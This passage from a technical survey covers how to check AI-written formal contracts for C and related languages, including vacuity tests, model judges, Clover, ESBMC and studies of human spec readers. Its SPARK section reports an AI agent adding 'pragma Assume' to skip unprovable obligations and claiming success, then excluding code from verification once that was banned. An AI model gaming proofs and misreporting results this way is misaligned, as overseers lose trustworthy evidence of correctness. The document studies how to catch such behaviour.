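A higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean better contracts. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus system got 77.0% of its programs accepted and the rival StarVerus got 73.4%, but Verus proved 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions vacuous, against 0.4% of StarVerus's. On the tasks that could be scored for both models, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, but there was no clear difference in how their contracts compared with the references. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised both acceptance and quality. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date.

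### Defects in the references

The comparison is only as good as the reference. Wang, Jiang and colleagues looked for suspicious references in two ways. They ran the vacuity tests on the references themselves, and they looked for tasks where contracts from several models all differed from the reference in the same direction. This selected 61 of the 762 references. Two reviewers compared each with its implementation, and an expert made the final decision. They found 36 candidate defects:

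- 20 left part of the behaviour unconstrained.
- 7 stated a condition wrongly, such as a range of values.
- 6 were vacuous.
- 3 concerned a property that Verus contracts cannot express.

Since the reviewers looked only at suspicious references, 36 out of 61 is not an estimate for the whole collection. They also judged the references against the code rather than a written requirement, so if the code was wrong, they could have approved a reference that was wrong in the same way.

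One defective reference, for `min_array`, had the same gap as the weakened `max_of`. It required the result to be no larger than any element but did not require it to be an element. According to a comment in the file, that clause was lost in translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included the clause, so all 11 failed Q₀ ⇒ Q and counted as not equivalent. After the researchers added the clause to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent. The remaining contract was the one that failed only because of empty arrays.

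A vacuous reference can also hide a vacuous contract. In 17 cases, Verus proved a generated contract both vacuous and equivalent to its reference, so the reference was vacuous too. An overseer should therefore run the vacuity tests on the reference before comparing a contract with it.

### Asking a model whether the contract fits the request

Most requests for C code are a sentence or two of English with no reference contract. A prover can't compare ACSL with English, so a person or a model has to. The alignment check in VeriGen-C does this by matching each clause of the request with clauses of the contract.

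A model's score for a contract depends heavily on what the model is given to compare it with. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had a model score each contract from 0 to 1 in two ways. Accepted contracts averaged 0.93 when the model was given the contract and the code, but 0.78 when it was given the reference contract instead of the code. A model that infers the purpose from the code mostly repeats what the proof has already established, which is that the code and the contract agree.

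A judge does better with evidence that comes from neither the code nor the contract. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) uses past bugs as this evidence. The judge receives a description of a bug, the developer's commit message and the human fix, and decides whether the generated contract documents the rule that the bug violated. It answers five times, and the majority answer is used. Voting removes some random errors, but not a misunderstanding that the judge repeats each time. The method also tests only for rules that past bugs have violated.

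*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for model judges. The study used 12 pairs of packages, each containing a program with its specification and proof in K, a framework for defining programming languages and proving claims about programs. One package in each pair was clean and the other had a planted defect, but all 24 passed their proofs. In one defective package, an added rule skipped the incorrect code and supplied the specified result directly. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and approved all 12 clean packages. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 75.8% to 100%, and planted defects may be easier to spot than those that arise under pressure to get a proof accepted. GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse when it reviewed its own contracts in the Codeforces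 experiment, though that was an older model on a different task.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the judge less to check, because it observes that a formula used as a guarantee only has to be sufficient, meaning that the request allows everything the formula allows. A formula used as an assumption only has to be necessary, meaning that it holds whenever the request requires it to. For a contract, these conditions are Q ⇒ Q₀ and P₀ ⇒ P, with the English request in place of the reference.

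Their method has a model write several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from stronger to weaker. For a guarantee, the search starts from a strong candidate that the judge has accepted and moves to a weaker one only if the judge agrees that the additional cases are acceptable. For example, the contract of `max_of` without "is an element" is weaker than the full contract because it also allows results larger than every element. The judge only has to decide whether the function may return such a result, which it clearly may not. This is easier than deciding whether a whole contract captures "return the largest element".

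If the judge wrongly answers no, the search stops early and keeps a contract that is stricter than necessary. Only a wrong yes lets a weak contract through. On 20 security statements from Amazon Web Services, experts judged that every formula the method selected was safe to enforce. When the same model instead answered one broad question about each candidate, it selected an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. In a further test of the method on 152 statements, it made at least three unsafe selections. The method has not been tried on C contracts, where quantifiers over arrays would make candidates hard for the solver to order.

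### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks whether code, contract and English description all agree, rather than asking a judge about the contract alone. The tool works with Dafny and GPT-4. For most of the checks, it gives the model only one of the three, has it rebuild another, and compares the result with the original.

| From | To | How Clover compares them |
|---|---|---|
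| Code | Contract | Dafny proves that the code meets the contract |
| Contract | Code | The model writes new code from the contract, and both versions run on the same inputs |
| Contract | Description | The model writes a new description and compares it with the original |
| Description | Contract | The model writes a new contract, and Dafny tries to prove the two equivalent |
| Description | Code | The model writes new code, and both versions run on the same inputs |
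| Code | Description | The model writes a new description and compares it with the original |

Clover accepts a program only if all six checks pass. Sun and colleagues use the maximum of an array as their example, so we can work out how Clover would treat the weakened `max_of`. Rebuilding the code from the contract is meant to catch contracts that are too weak. But a model given "no element exceeds the result" may well guess that the function returns the maximum and write the correct loop, so the weak contract could pass this check. Generating the contract from the description is more reliable here. GPT-4 wrote both clauses from "returns the maximum value in the array", and Dafny could not prove them equivalent to a contract with only one.

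On a set of textbook-level programs that Sun and colleagues wrote by hand, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found 6 incorrect programs in an existing human-written collection. Clover rejects some correct programs because it requires all six checks to pass, and some of these may have failed only because Dafny could not prove two equivalent contracts equivalent. Clover also assumes that each component determines a single result for every input. A search function that may return any matching position breaks this assumption, because a rebuilt version could correctly return a different position from the original.

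### When one model wrote everything

When Clover asks the model to rebuild a component, it hides the original so the model can't copy it. But Sun and colleagues note that separate calls to the same model can still share its biases. If the model takes "the largest element" to mean the largest in absolute value, it can make the same mistake in the code, the contract and every rebuilt version, and all six checks will pass. The risk is greatest when the model also wrote the description, so an overseer should use the user's original wording instead.

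Agreement is therefore good evidence against random slips but not against shared misunderstandings. Suppose a model makes a random slip in one contract out of ten and misreads one request out of fifty the same way every time. Comparing several of its contracts for the same request would catch most of the slips but none of the repeated misreadings, however many contracts it wrote. Using different models should help, as it did with `min_array`, though models trained on similar text may share some misreadings.

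Writing the contract without seeing the code is another way to make agreement more informative, but far fewer proofs succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared the two approaches for ACSL on correct C programs. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, WP proved its specifications in 183 of 500 attempts (36.6%). When the tested models were given only the requirement and the function's signature, WP proved 5 of their 663 specifications in one class of complex programs and none in another. This is probably in part because WP needs loop invariants, which are hard to write without seeing the loop. A sensible compromise is to have one model write the contract from the request, freeze it, and have another model add the loop annotations after reading the code.

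### An older version as the reference

Much AI-written C replaces code that already works. If people trust the old version, it can serve as the reference, and nobody has to write down everything it does. Charalambous and colleagues use this to check whether a new version has changed any behaviour that its callers depend on. Their example is a function that shrinks a box. The old version forgets to shrink the height, and the new one fixes that:

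```c
void shrink(const box_t *b, box_t *o)   /* old */
{ o->w = b->w - 2;  o->h = b->h; }

void shrink(const box_t *b, box_t *o)   /* new */
{ o->w = b->w - 2;  o->h = b->h - 2; }
```

The caller reads only the width, so the corrected height does not affect it, though a full comparison would report the height as a difference. The contract can therefore be partial. It requires the new width to be the old width minus 2, allows the function to write both fields, and leaves the value of the height unspecified.

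A language model proposes the contract, and ESBMC does the checking. ESBMC is a model checker for C that searches for inputs that break a stated property. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, describe its two ways of using a contract. "Enforce" checks that a function's body meets its contract, as WP does. "Replace" removes the body and lets the function return anything the contract allows. The comparison uses both:

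1. ESBMC enforces the contract C on the old version. If this succeeds, C allows everything the old version can do.
2. ESBMC replaces the old version with C, runs the new version on the same arbitrary input, and checks that the outputs agree on the part the caller reads.

If both steps succeed, the old and new versions agree on that part for every input covered by the check. By step 1, the old version's output is one that C allows, and by step 2, every output that C allows agrees with the new version's output on that part.

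In this method, a weak contract causes a false alarm instead of hiding a bug. Suppose C is the `max_of` contract without "is an element". For [5, 3, 7], C allows any `int` that is at least 7. A correct new version returns 7, but C also allows 9, so step 2 fails. If the new version returns `INT_MAX`, step 2 also fails, because C allows 7. Proving that both versions meet C would not show that they return the same value, since the correct loop and `return INT_MAX;` both meet it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect when they deliberately weakened a postcondition in a test program. The body still met its contract, but the check of the caller failed even though the code was correct. *Function Contracts*, in ESBMC's documentation, warns that a failure in replace mode may not be a real bug.

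An impossible precondition would still make step 1 succeed vacuously. Charalambous and colleagues guard against this with a vacuity probe that tests whether the precondition can hold, as WP's smoke test does at a function's entry. If it can't, their tool reports the result as inconclusive rather than successful. A precondition that can hold but is too strict, such as `n <= 2`, should show up in step 2, where ESBMC has to prove the precondition before it may use the contract.

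A check can also be empty for reasons unrelated to the precondition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues first ran six benchmark programs that called `abort()` whenever a property failed. ESBMC treats `abort()` as the end of that execution, not as an error, so it never checked the property. All six programs passed, and they also passed with the property negated. In another case study, the researchers paired each successful check with a deliberately broken version that had to fail, and two of these controls exposed mistakes in their setup. An overseer can test any comparison the same way by running it once on a new version known to be wrong.

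Charalambous and colleagues tested the method on 272 pairs of C programs, some equivalent and some not. Without contracts, their checker reached a verdict on 70 pairs and never called two different programs equivalent. With contracts from Claude Opus 4.8, it reached a verdict on 35 more. It judged all 35 pairs different, and by the collection's labels, 9 of these verdicts were right and 26 were false alarms. The contracts therefore did not help certify any more pairs as equivalent, which is the verdict an overseer would want for a harmless rewrite. Some of the false alarms across the whole test came from wrong labels, since Charalambous and colleagues found nine pairs labelled equivalent that are not.

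The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions terminate and the old version had no memory errors or other run-time faults. It also depends on whether someone has correctly identified what callers read. If a second caller uses the height of the box, a comparison of widths will not detect a change in height. Any functional mistake in the old version also becomes part of the reference. For example, if the old `max_of` returned 0 for [-5, -3], a new version that returned 0 would pass, and one that correctly returned -3 would fail.

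## What function contracts leave out, and what people must still read

A contract can match its reference in every clause and still omit something the user needed, because the reference omits it too. Adding a clause would fix some omissions. Others involve properties that `requires`, `assigns` and `ensures` can't describe, such as how long a function takes, and need a different kind of check.

### Gaps that one more clause would fill

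Suppose `sum_of(a, n, out)` should store the sum of an array in `*out` and return 0, or return an error code if the sum doesn't fit in an `int`. A plausible contract is:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1)) && \valid(out);
    requires \separated(out, a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  *out;
    ensures  \result == 0 ==> is_sum(a, n, *out);
*/
int sum_of(const int *a, int n, int *out);
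```

Here `is_sum` holds when its last argument is the sum of the `n` elements. The body `return -1;` meets this contract because the contract describes success but never requires it. The contract lacks a clause requiring the function to return 0 whenever the sum fits. It also leaves open whether `*out` keeps its old value after an error, which matters if the caller uses `*out` afterward.

Someone also has to decide what the function should do on overflow, for example when the input is [2000000000, 2000000000]. An author who wants an easy proof can rule that array out with a precondition, but then the error code has no purpose.

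All of these are ordinary weaknesses, and a reviewer who remembers to try the error cases can expose them with wrong programs such as `return -1;`.

### Rules for a whole program

The full contract of `max_of` does not stop the body from also sending the result over a network. If the sending function's own contract has the clause `assigns \nothing`, WP accepts the call. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Scania truck software, where a module that controls one component must not call certain functions in other modules.

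Their solution is a separate interface contract for each module. It lists the outside functions the module may call and the order in which it may call them. For example, a module must create a signal before reading it. A Frama-C plug-in called VerNFR checks the list of permitted calls but not yet their order, although an older plug-in, Aoraï, can verify allowed sequences of calls.

Other program-wide rules are about data. In *MetAcsl*, Robles, Kosmatov and colleagues (2018) verified a small system that labels pages of memory as confidential or public. One rule was that only the function `page_encrypt` may change the label of a page in use. An `assigns` clause can't express this rule, because any function that calls `page_encrypt` must list the label in its own `assigns` clause, which then permits that function to change the label directly.

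MetAcsl, another Frama-C plug-in, lets the author state the rule once for the whole program. In the notation of the 2018 paper:

```c
/*@ meta M2: \forall function f;
      !\subset(f, {page_encrypt}) ==> \writing(f),
      \forall int page; 0 <= page < PAGE_NB
        && metadata[page].status == ALLOCATED
        ==> \separated(\written, &metadata[page].level);
*/
```

The second line selects every function except `page_encrypt` and applies the rule wherever such a function writes to memory. `\written` is the location about to change, and the rest requires it to be separate from the label (`level`) of every page in use.

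MetAcsl turns the rule into ordinary assertions. Before each assignment in the selected functions, it inserts the condition with the actual location in place of `\written`, and WP tries to prove the result. The paper's example includes a faulty function that allocates a page:

```c
fp->status = ALLOCATED;
fp->level  = user_level;
```

The assertion before the first line holds, but the one before the second fails because the page is already in use when its label changes. After Robles and colleagues swapped the two lines, WP proved every assertion generated from this rule.

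A reviewer can then read one rule instead of piecing it together from many contracts. The reviewer should check the list of exempt functions as carefully as the rule, since adding a name to it switches the rule off for that function. The 2018 design inserts no assertion before a function call, so a write inside a library function without a body would go unchecked.

### Properties that compare two runs

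A contract describes one call at a time, but some faults appear only when someone compares two calls. Suppose `pick` chooses one of `n` servers, any of which will do, and has access to a secret key:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 2;
    assigns  \result \from n, key;
    ensures  0 <= \result < n;
    relational \forall int m, k1, k2;
      \callset(\call(pick, m, k1, id1), \call(pick, m, k2, id2)) ==>
      \callresult(id1) == \callresult(id2);
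*/
int pick(int n, int key) { return key > 0; }
```

Every call returns a valid server number, so the function satisfies its `ensures` clause. But anyone who sees which server it chose learns whether the key is positive. The `relational` clause rules this out by requiring two calls with the same number of servers and different keys to return the same result.

That clause isn't part of standard ACSL. It belongs to RPP, a Frama-C plug-in that Blatter, Kosmatov and colleagues (2018), in *Static and Dynamic Verification of Relational Properties on Self-Composed C Code*, describe. RPP generates a new function that contains a copy of the body for each call, with separate variables, and ends with an assertion that relates the results. For `pick` it would look roughly like this:

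```c
void wrapper(int m, int k1, int k2)
{
  int r1 = k1 > 0;
  int r2 = k2 > 0;
  //@ assert r1 == r2;
}
```

WP can treat this as a single run. It can't prove the assertion, because the keys 5 and -5 give different results, 1 and 0. If the body were `return 0;`, the proof should succeed.

The problem arises because the contract allows `pick` to return more than one result for the same input. The full contract of `max_of` allows only one result for each array, so the result can't reveal anything else.

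Secrecy is one of several uses of RPP. Blatter and colleagues also used it to check whether comparison functions, which sorting code relies on, are consistent. For example, if x counts as greater than y, then y must count as less than x. They translated flawed and corrected versions from Java. When WP couldn't prove a property, they used STADY to look for a counterexample, and it almost always found one.

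The function bodies that RPP copies can grow too large for WP, as happened with a function that compares poker hands. RPP also assumes that the calls use separate memory. In 2018 it had no way to relate the loops of two runs to each other, which many proofs that compare runs need.

### Time, other threads and the machine

RPP compares results, but a secret can also leak through running time, which neither ACSL contracts nor WP's proof obligations describe. For example, a function that compares a password with a guess might return as soon as two characters differ. It can meet the contract "returns 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise", yet its running time reveals how many leading characters of the guess were right. Cryptographic code is therefore supposed to be constant-time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on secrets.

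Function contracts also don't cover deadlines. The scheduler in a Scania control unit calls each module every 10 milliseconds, but a module can meet its ACSL contract and still take too long. A loop variant limits the number of passes through a loop, but it doesn't give a time in milliseconds and isn't part of the function's contract. Contracts also don't cover memory use, such as the stack space that deep recursion takes up.

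Other threads can invalidate a proof. WP's proof of `max_of` assumes that the array doesn't change during the call. If another thread changes the 7 in [5, 3, 7] to 1 just after the loop reads it, `max_of` returns 7, which is no longer in the array. Someone must check that no other thread writes to the array during the call, for example by confirming that every access uses the same lock.

The proof is about the C source code, but the machine runs the compiled code, and a compiler bug could make the two behave differently. A verified compiler such as CompCert reduces this risk, but hardware faults are still possible.

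### Defects that survived 49,280 proofs

The best record of what proofs miss in practice comes from SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification, rather than from C. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. The human supervisor chose directions and reviewed results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, sends proof obligations through Why3 to SMT solvers, much as WP does, so the findings should carry over to C fairly well. GNATprove checks for run-time errors by default, whereas WP needs an option such as `-wp-rte`.

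The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. (Of these, 5,039 belong to a hash map that a person had written and specified.) What the proofs established varied a great deal:

| What the agents built | Strongest proof | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Computes the specified function | Standard test vectors; timing tools for AES and X25519 |
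| Encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM and FrodoKEM | No run-time errors, plus one narrow round-trip property | Standard test vectors; timing tools for ML-KEM and FrodoKEM |
| Certificate authority | Parsing matches the specified format; elsewhere, no run-time errors | Unit tests and use over TLS |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | No run-time errors | Connections to strongSwan |
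| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | No run-time errors | Test vectors; connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
| SSH transport | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH |

For most of these components, the proofs showed that the code wouldn't crash or read outside its memory, but not that it worked as intended.

One defect was in FrodoKEM, which has to pack a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed every proof and the official test vectors for the smallest version, but the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake. GNATprove had checked FrodoKEM only for run-time errors, so the defect seems better described as a missing postcondition than as a correct proof of a wrong specification, which is how Philipp presents it. One clause giving the right number of bits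 for each version would have made the proof fail.

The second defect was in the agent's SSH code. In SSH, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, and so did the initial handshake, which doesn't depend on that order. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would presumably have worked together, since both would have made the same swap. A clause fixing the order of the hashed values could have filled this gap too, but if the agent had written it from the same misreading, the proof would still have succeeded.

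A third problem was a gap in the proof, not in a contract. When the agent couldn't prove some obligations for ML-KEM, it added `pragma Assume` statements, which make GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and reported success. ACSL's `admit` could be misused in the same way. Human review caught the added statements. After Philipp prohibited using `pragma Assume` this way, the agent began excluding parts of the code from verification instead. A complete ban on exclusions was impossible because some code, such as code that handles network sockets, has to be excluded.

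Timing was the clearest example of a property that functional contracts could not cover. Philipp used two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to check the components listed in the table, and required the code to pass them before accepting it. The tools can miss a timing leak that their runs don't trigger. The network protocols' secrecy and authentication guarantees had no proof, and Philipp proposes adding Tamarin, a protocol verifier, for those.

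Both coding defects were therefore omissions that an ordinary contract could have avoided. That doesn't mean the other kind is rare, because these defects were found through test vectors and connections to other programs, which are good at finding wrong outputs.

### When the contract is longer than the code

An overseer who trusts WP doesn't need to read the code, the loop invariants or the contracts of inner functions. The overseer still has to read the outermost contracts and every definition they use, the contracts of outside functions, which WP assumes, and any program-wide rules.

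Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, argues that reading the specification can replace code review entirely, and estimates that it would take over 90% less attention. In an illustrative example, a reviewer reads a 15-line change to the specification instead of 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof. Hickey plans to test the estimate.

Amilon and colleagues give figures for a real C module, which warns the driver when the steering fluid runs low:

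| Part of the module | Lines |
|---|---|
| C code | 88 |
| ACSL contracts of its two entry functions | 127 |
| ACSL contracts of the outside functions it may call | 109 |
| Interface contract | 35 |

The reader would have to read 271 lines of contract instead of 88 lines of code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote longer versions of the module, about 180 lines each, but the contracts were longer still, and WP timed out on those versions. The ratio was even higher for the verified smart-card program, which had more than four lines of ACSL for each line of C, though some of those lines may have been there only to help the provers.

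How much reading a contract saves probably depends on the kind of code. A fast sorting routine can be long and intricate and still have a contract of only a few lines. Control software consists largely of separate cases, and its contract has to cover the same cases.

Contracts may save reviewers more reading over time. *Contracts in Practice* (2012) studied 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java and found that contracts changed much less often than the code they described. If the same holds for ACSL, a reviewer who has read a contract once can accept many new versions of the code without rereading the contract.

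### Experiments on people who read specifications

Fewer lines help only if people notice when the lines are wrong. The most direct evidence comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for what must be true at which times. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed 62 people a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification of how a robot team would move. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. There were three possible answers:

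- The specification is valid.
- No plan can meet it.
- It allows a plan that loses.

In terms of contracts, the second answer corresponds to a contradiction and the third to a contract that is too weak.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications. Most of their answers about valid specifications were right, but most about specifications that allowed a loss were wrong. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were also overconfident. Showing the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

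In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Each of 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group only gave answers. The other two first had to draw routes that met the specification, and one of these groups was also told whether each route met it.

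| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% |

The differences weren't statistically significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. These averages leave out eight participants who apparently gave up. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn routes that met it. So they understood enough of the notation to find winning routes but missed the losing one.

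STL is harder to read than the contract of `max_of`, and many of the participants were complete beginners. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, tested a task closer to reading ACSL. Its 86 participants judged whether postconditions correctly described short functions. Each function came with a correct postcondition and an incorrect one. But WP would already reject an incorrect postcondition, so an overseer reading a proved contract has to notice missing clauses instead.

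*SpecSyn* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from ACSL about missing clauses. Seventeen graduate students trained in ACSL and WP rated contracts from 1 to 5 for how well they captured what a function was meant to do. Some contracts came from four automatic systems and others were human-written references, but the students didn't know which were which. The middle column gives the share of reference clauses, including loop annotations, that each system covered across a larger benchmark when it used GPT-5.

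| Source of the contract | Reference clauses covered | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 100% | 3.95 |
| SpecSyn | 76% | 4.07 |
| SpecGen | 60% | 3.92 |
| Preguss | 31% | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec | 16% | 1.62 |

The students clearly noticed when most of the content was missing, but they rated SpecSyn and SpecGen about as highly as the references, even though those systems usually left out between a quarter and two fifths of the clauses. The students rated contracts for only 14 functions, though, and coverage on those may have been better than average. They also gave a general rating instead of searching for gaps. Even so, a trained reader's favourable impression looks like poor evidence that a contract is complete.

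### Making the reading more reliable

There is little evidence that people would judge contracts better if the contracts were short and built from clearly named definitions. In both STL experiments, longer or more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder to judge, at least within the range tested. Clear names can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work by Vinter in which trained computer scientists read specifications in Z notation. When a specification referred to real-world things, the readers relied on what they knew about those things instead of following the logic. A reader who trusts the name `is_max` is likely to do the same, and may not notice that its definition is `r >= 0`.

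Hickey has designed a readability experiment that includes a specification with one deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory. Nobody has run it yet. For now, short contracts are worth having mainly because they save time.

There is a stronger case for fixing the contract before anyone writes the code, because a model then can't weaken it to get a proof. Amilon and colleagues built their process this way, trusting the contracts but not the code. For a second Scania module, which guards a gearbox, code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed WP and every other check.

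Each module took about two weeks of an engineer's time, most of it spent on the ACSL contracts. The written requirements for the steering-fluid module were poor, so the engineers settled the unclear points by studying the existing code. New software has no existing code to study, so an author who wants to write the contract first will often have to ask the user questions, which is probably worth doing anyway.

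Having different people or agents write the contract and the code should reduce the risk that both contain the same misreading. The SPARK study partly supports this, since the FrodoKEM test vectors and OpenSSH, which other people had written, exposed the two coding defects. This is evidence for independent checks, but not yet for independent contracts. Philipp proposes having separate agents derive code and tests from the same standard but didn't try it, and how often such agents would make the same mistake is an open question.

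Contracts are also harder to prove when models write them without seeing the code, and WP proved very few of them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* therefore also studies a compromise in which the model first reasons about the requirement and only then uses the code and the verifier's messages to refine the contract.

When the contract and the code have independent authors, disagreements between the two also give people something easier to judge than a formula. If one model reads "the largest element" as the largest in absolute value, the contract and the code disagree about [-9, 4], and the user can decide whether the answer should be 4 or -9 without reading any ACSL. Hurley and colleagues suggest something similar, a tool that automatically shows reviewers the edge cases a specification allows. Their participants had to find those cases themselves,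 so whether such a tool would help people catch more bad specifications is still untested.
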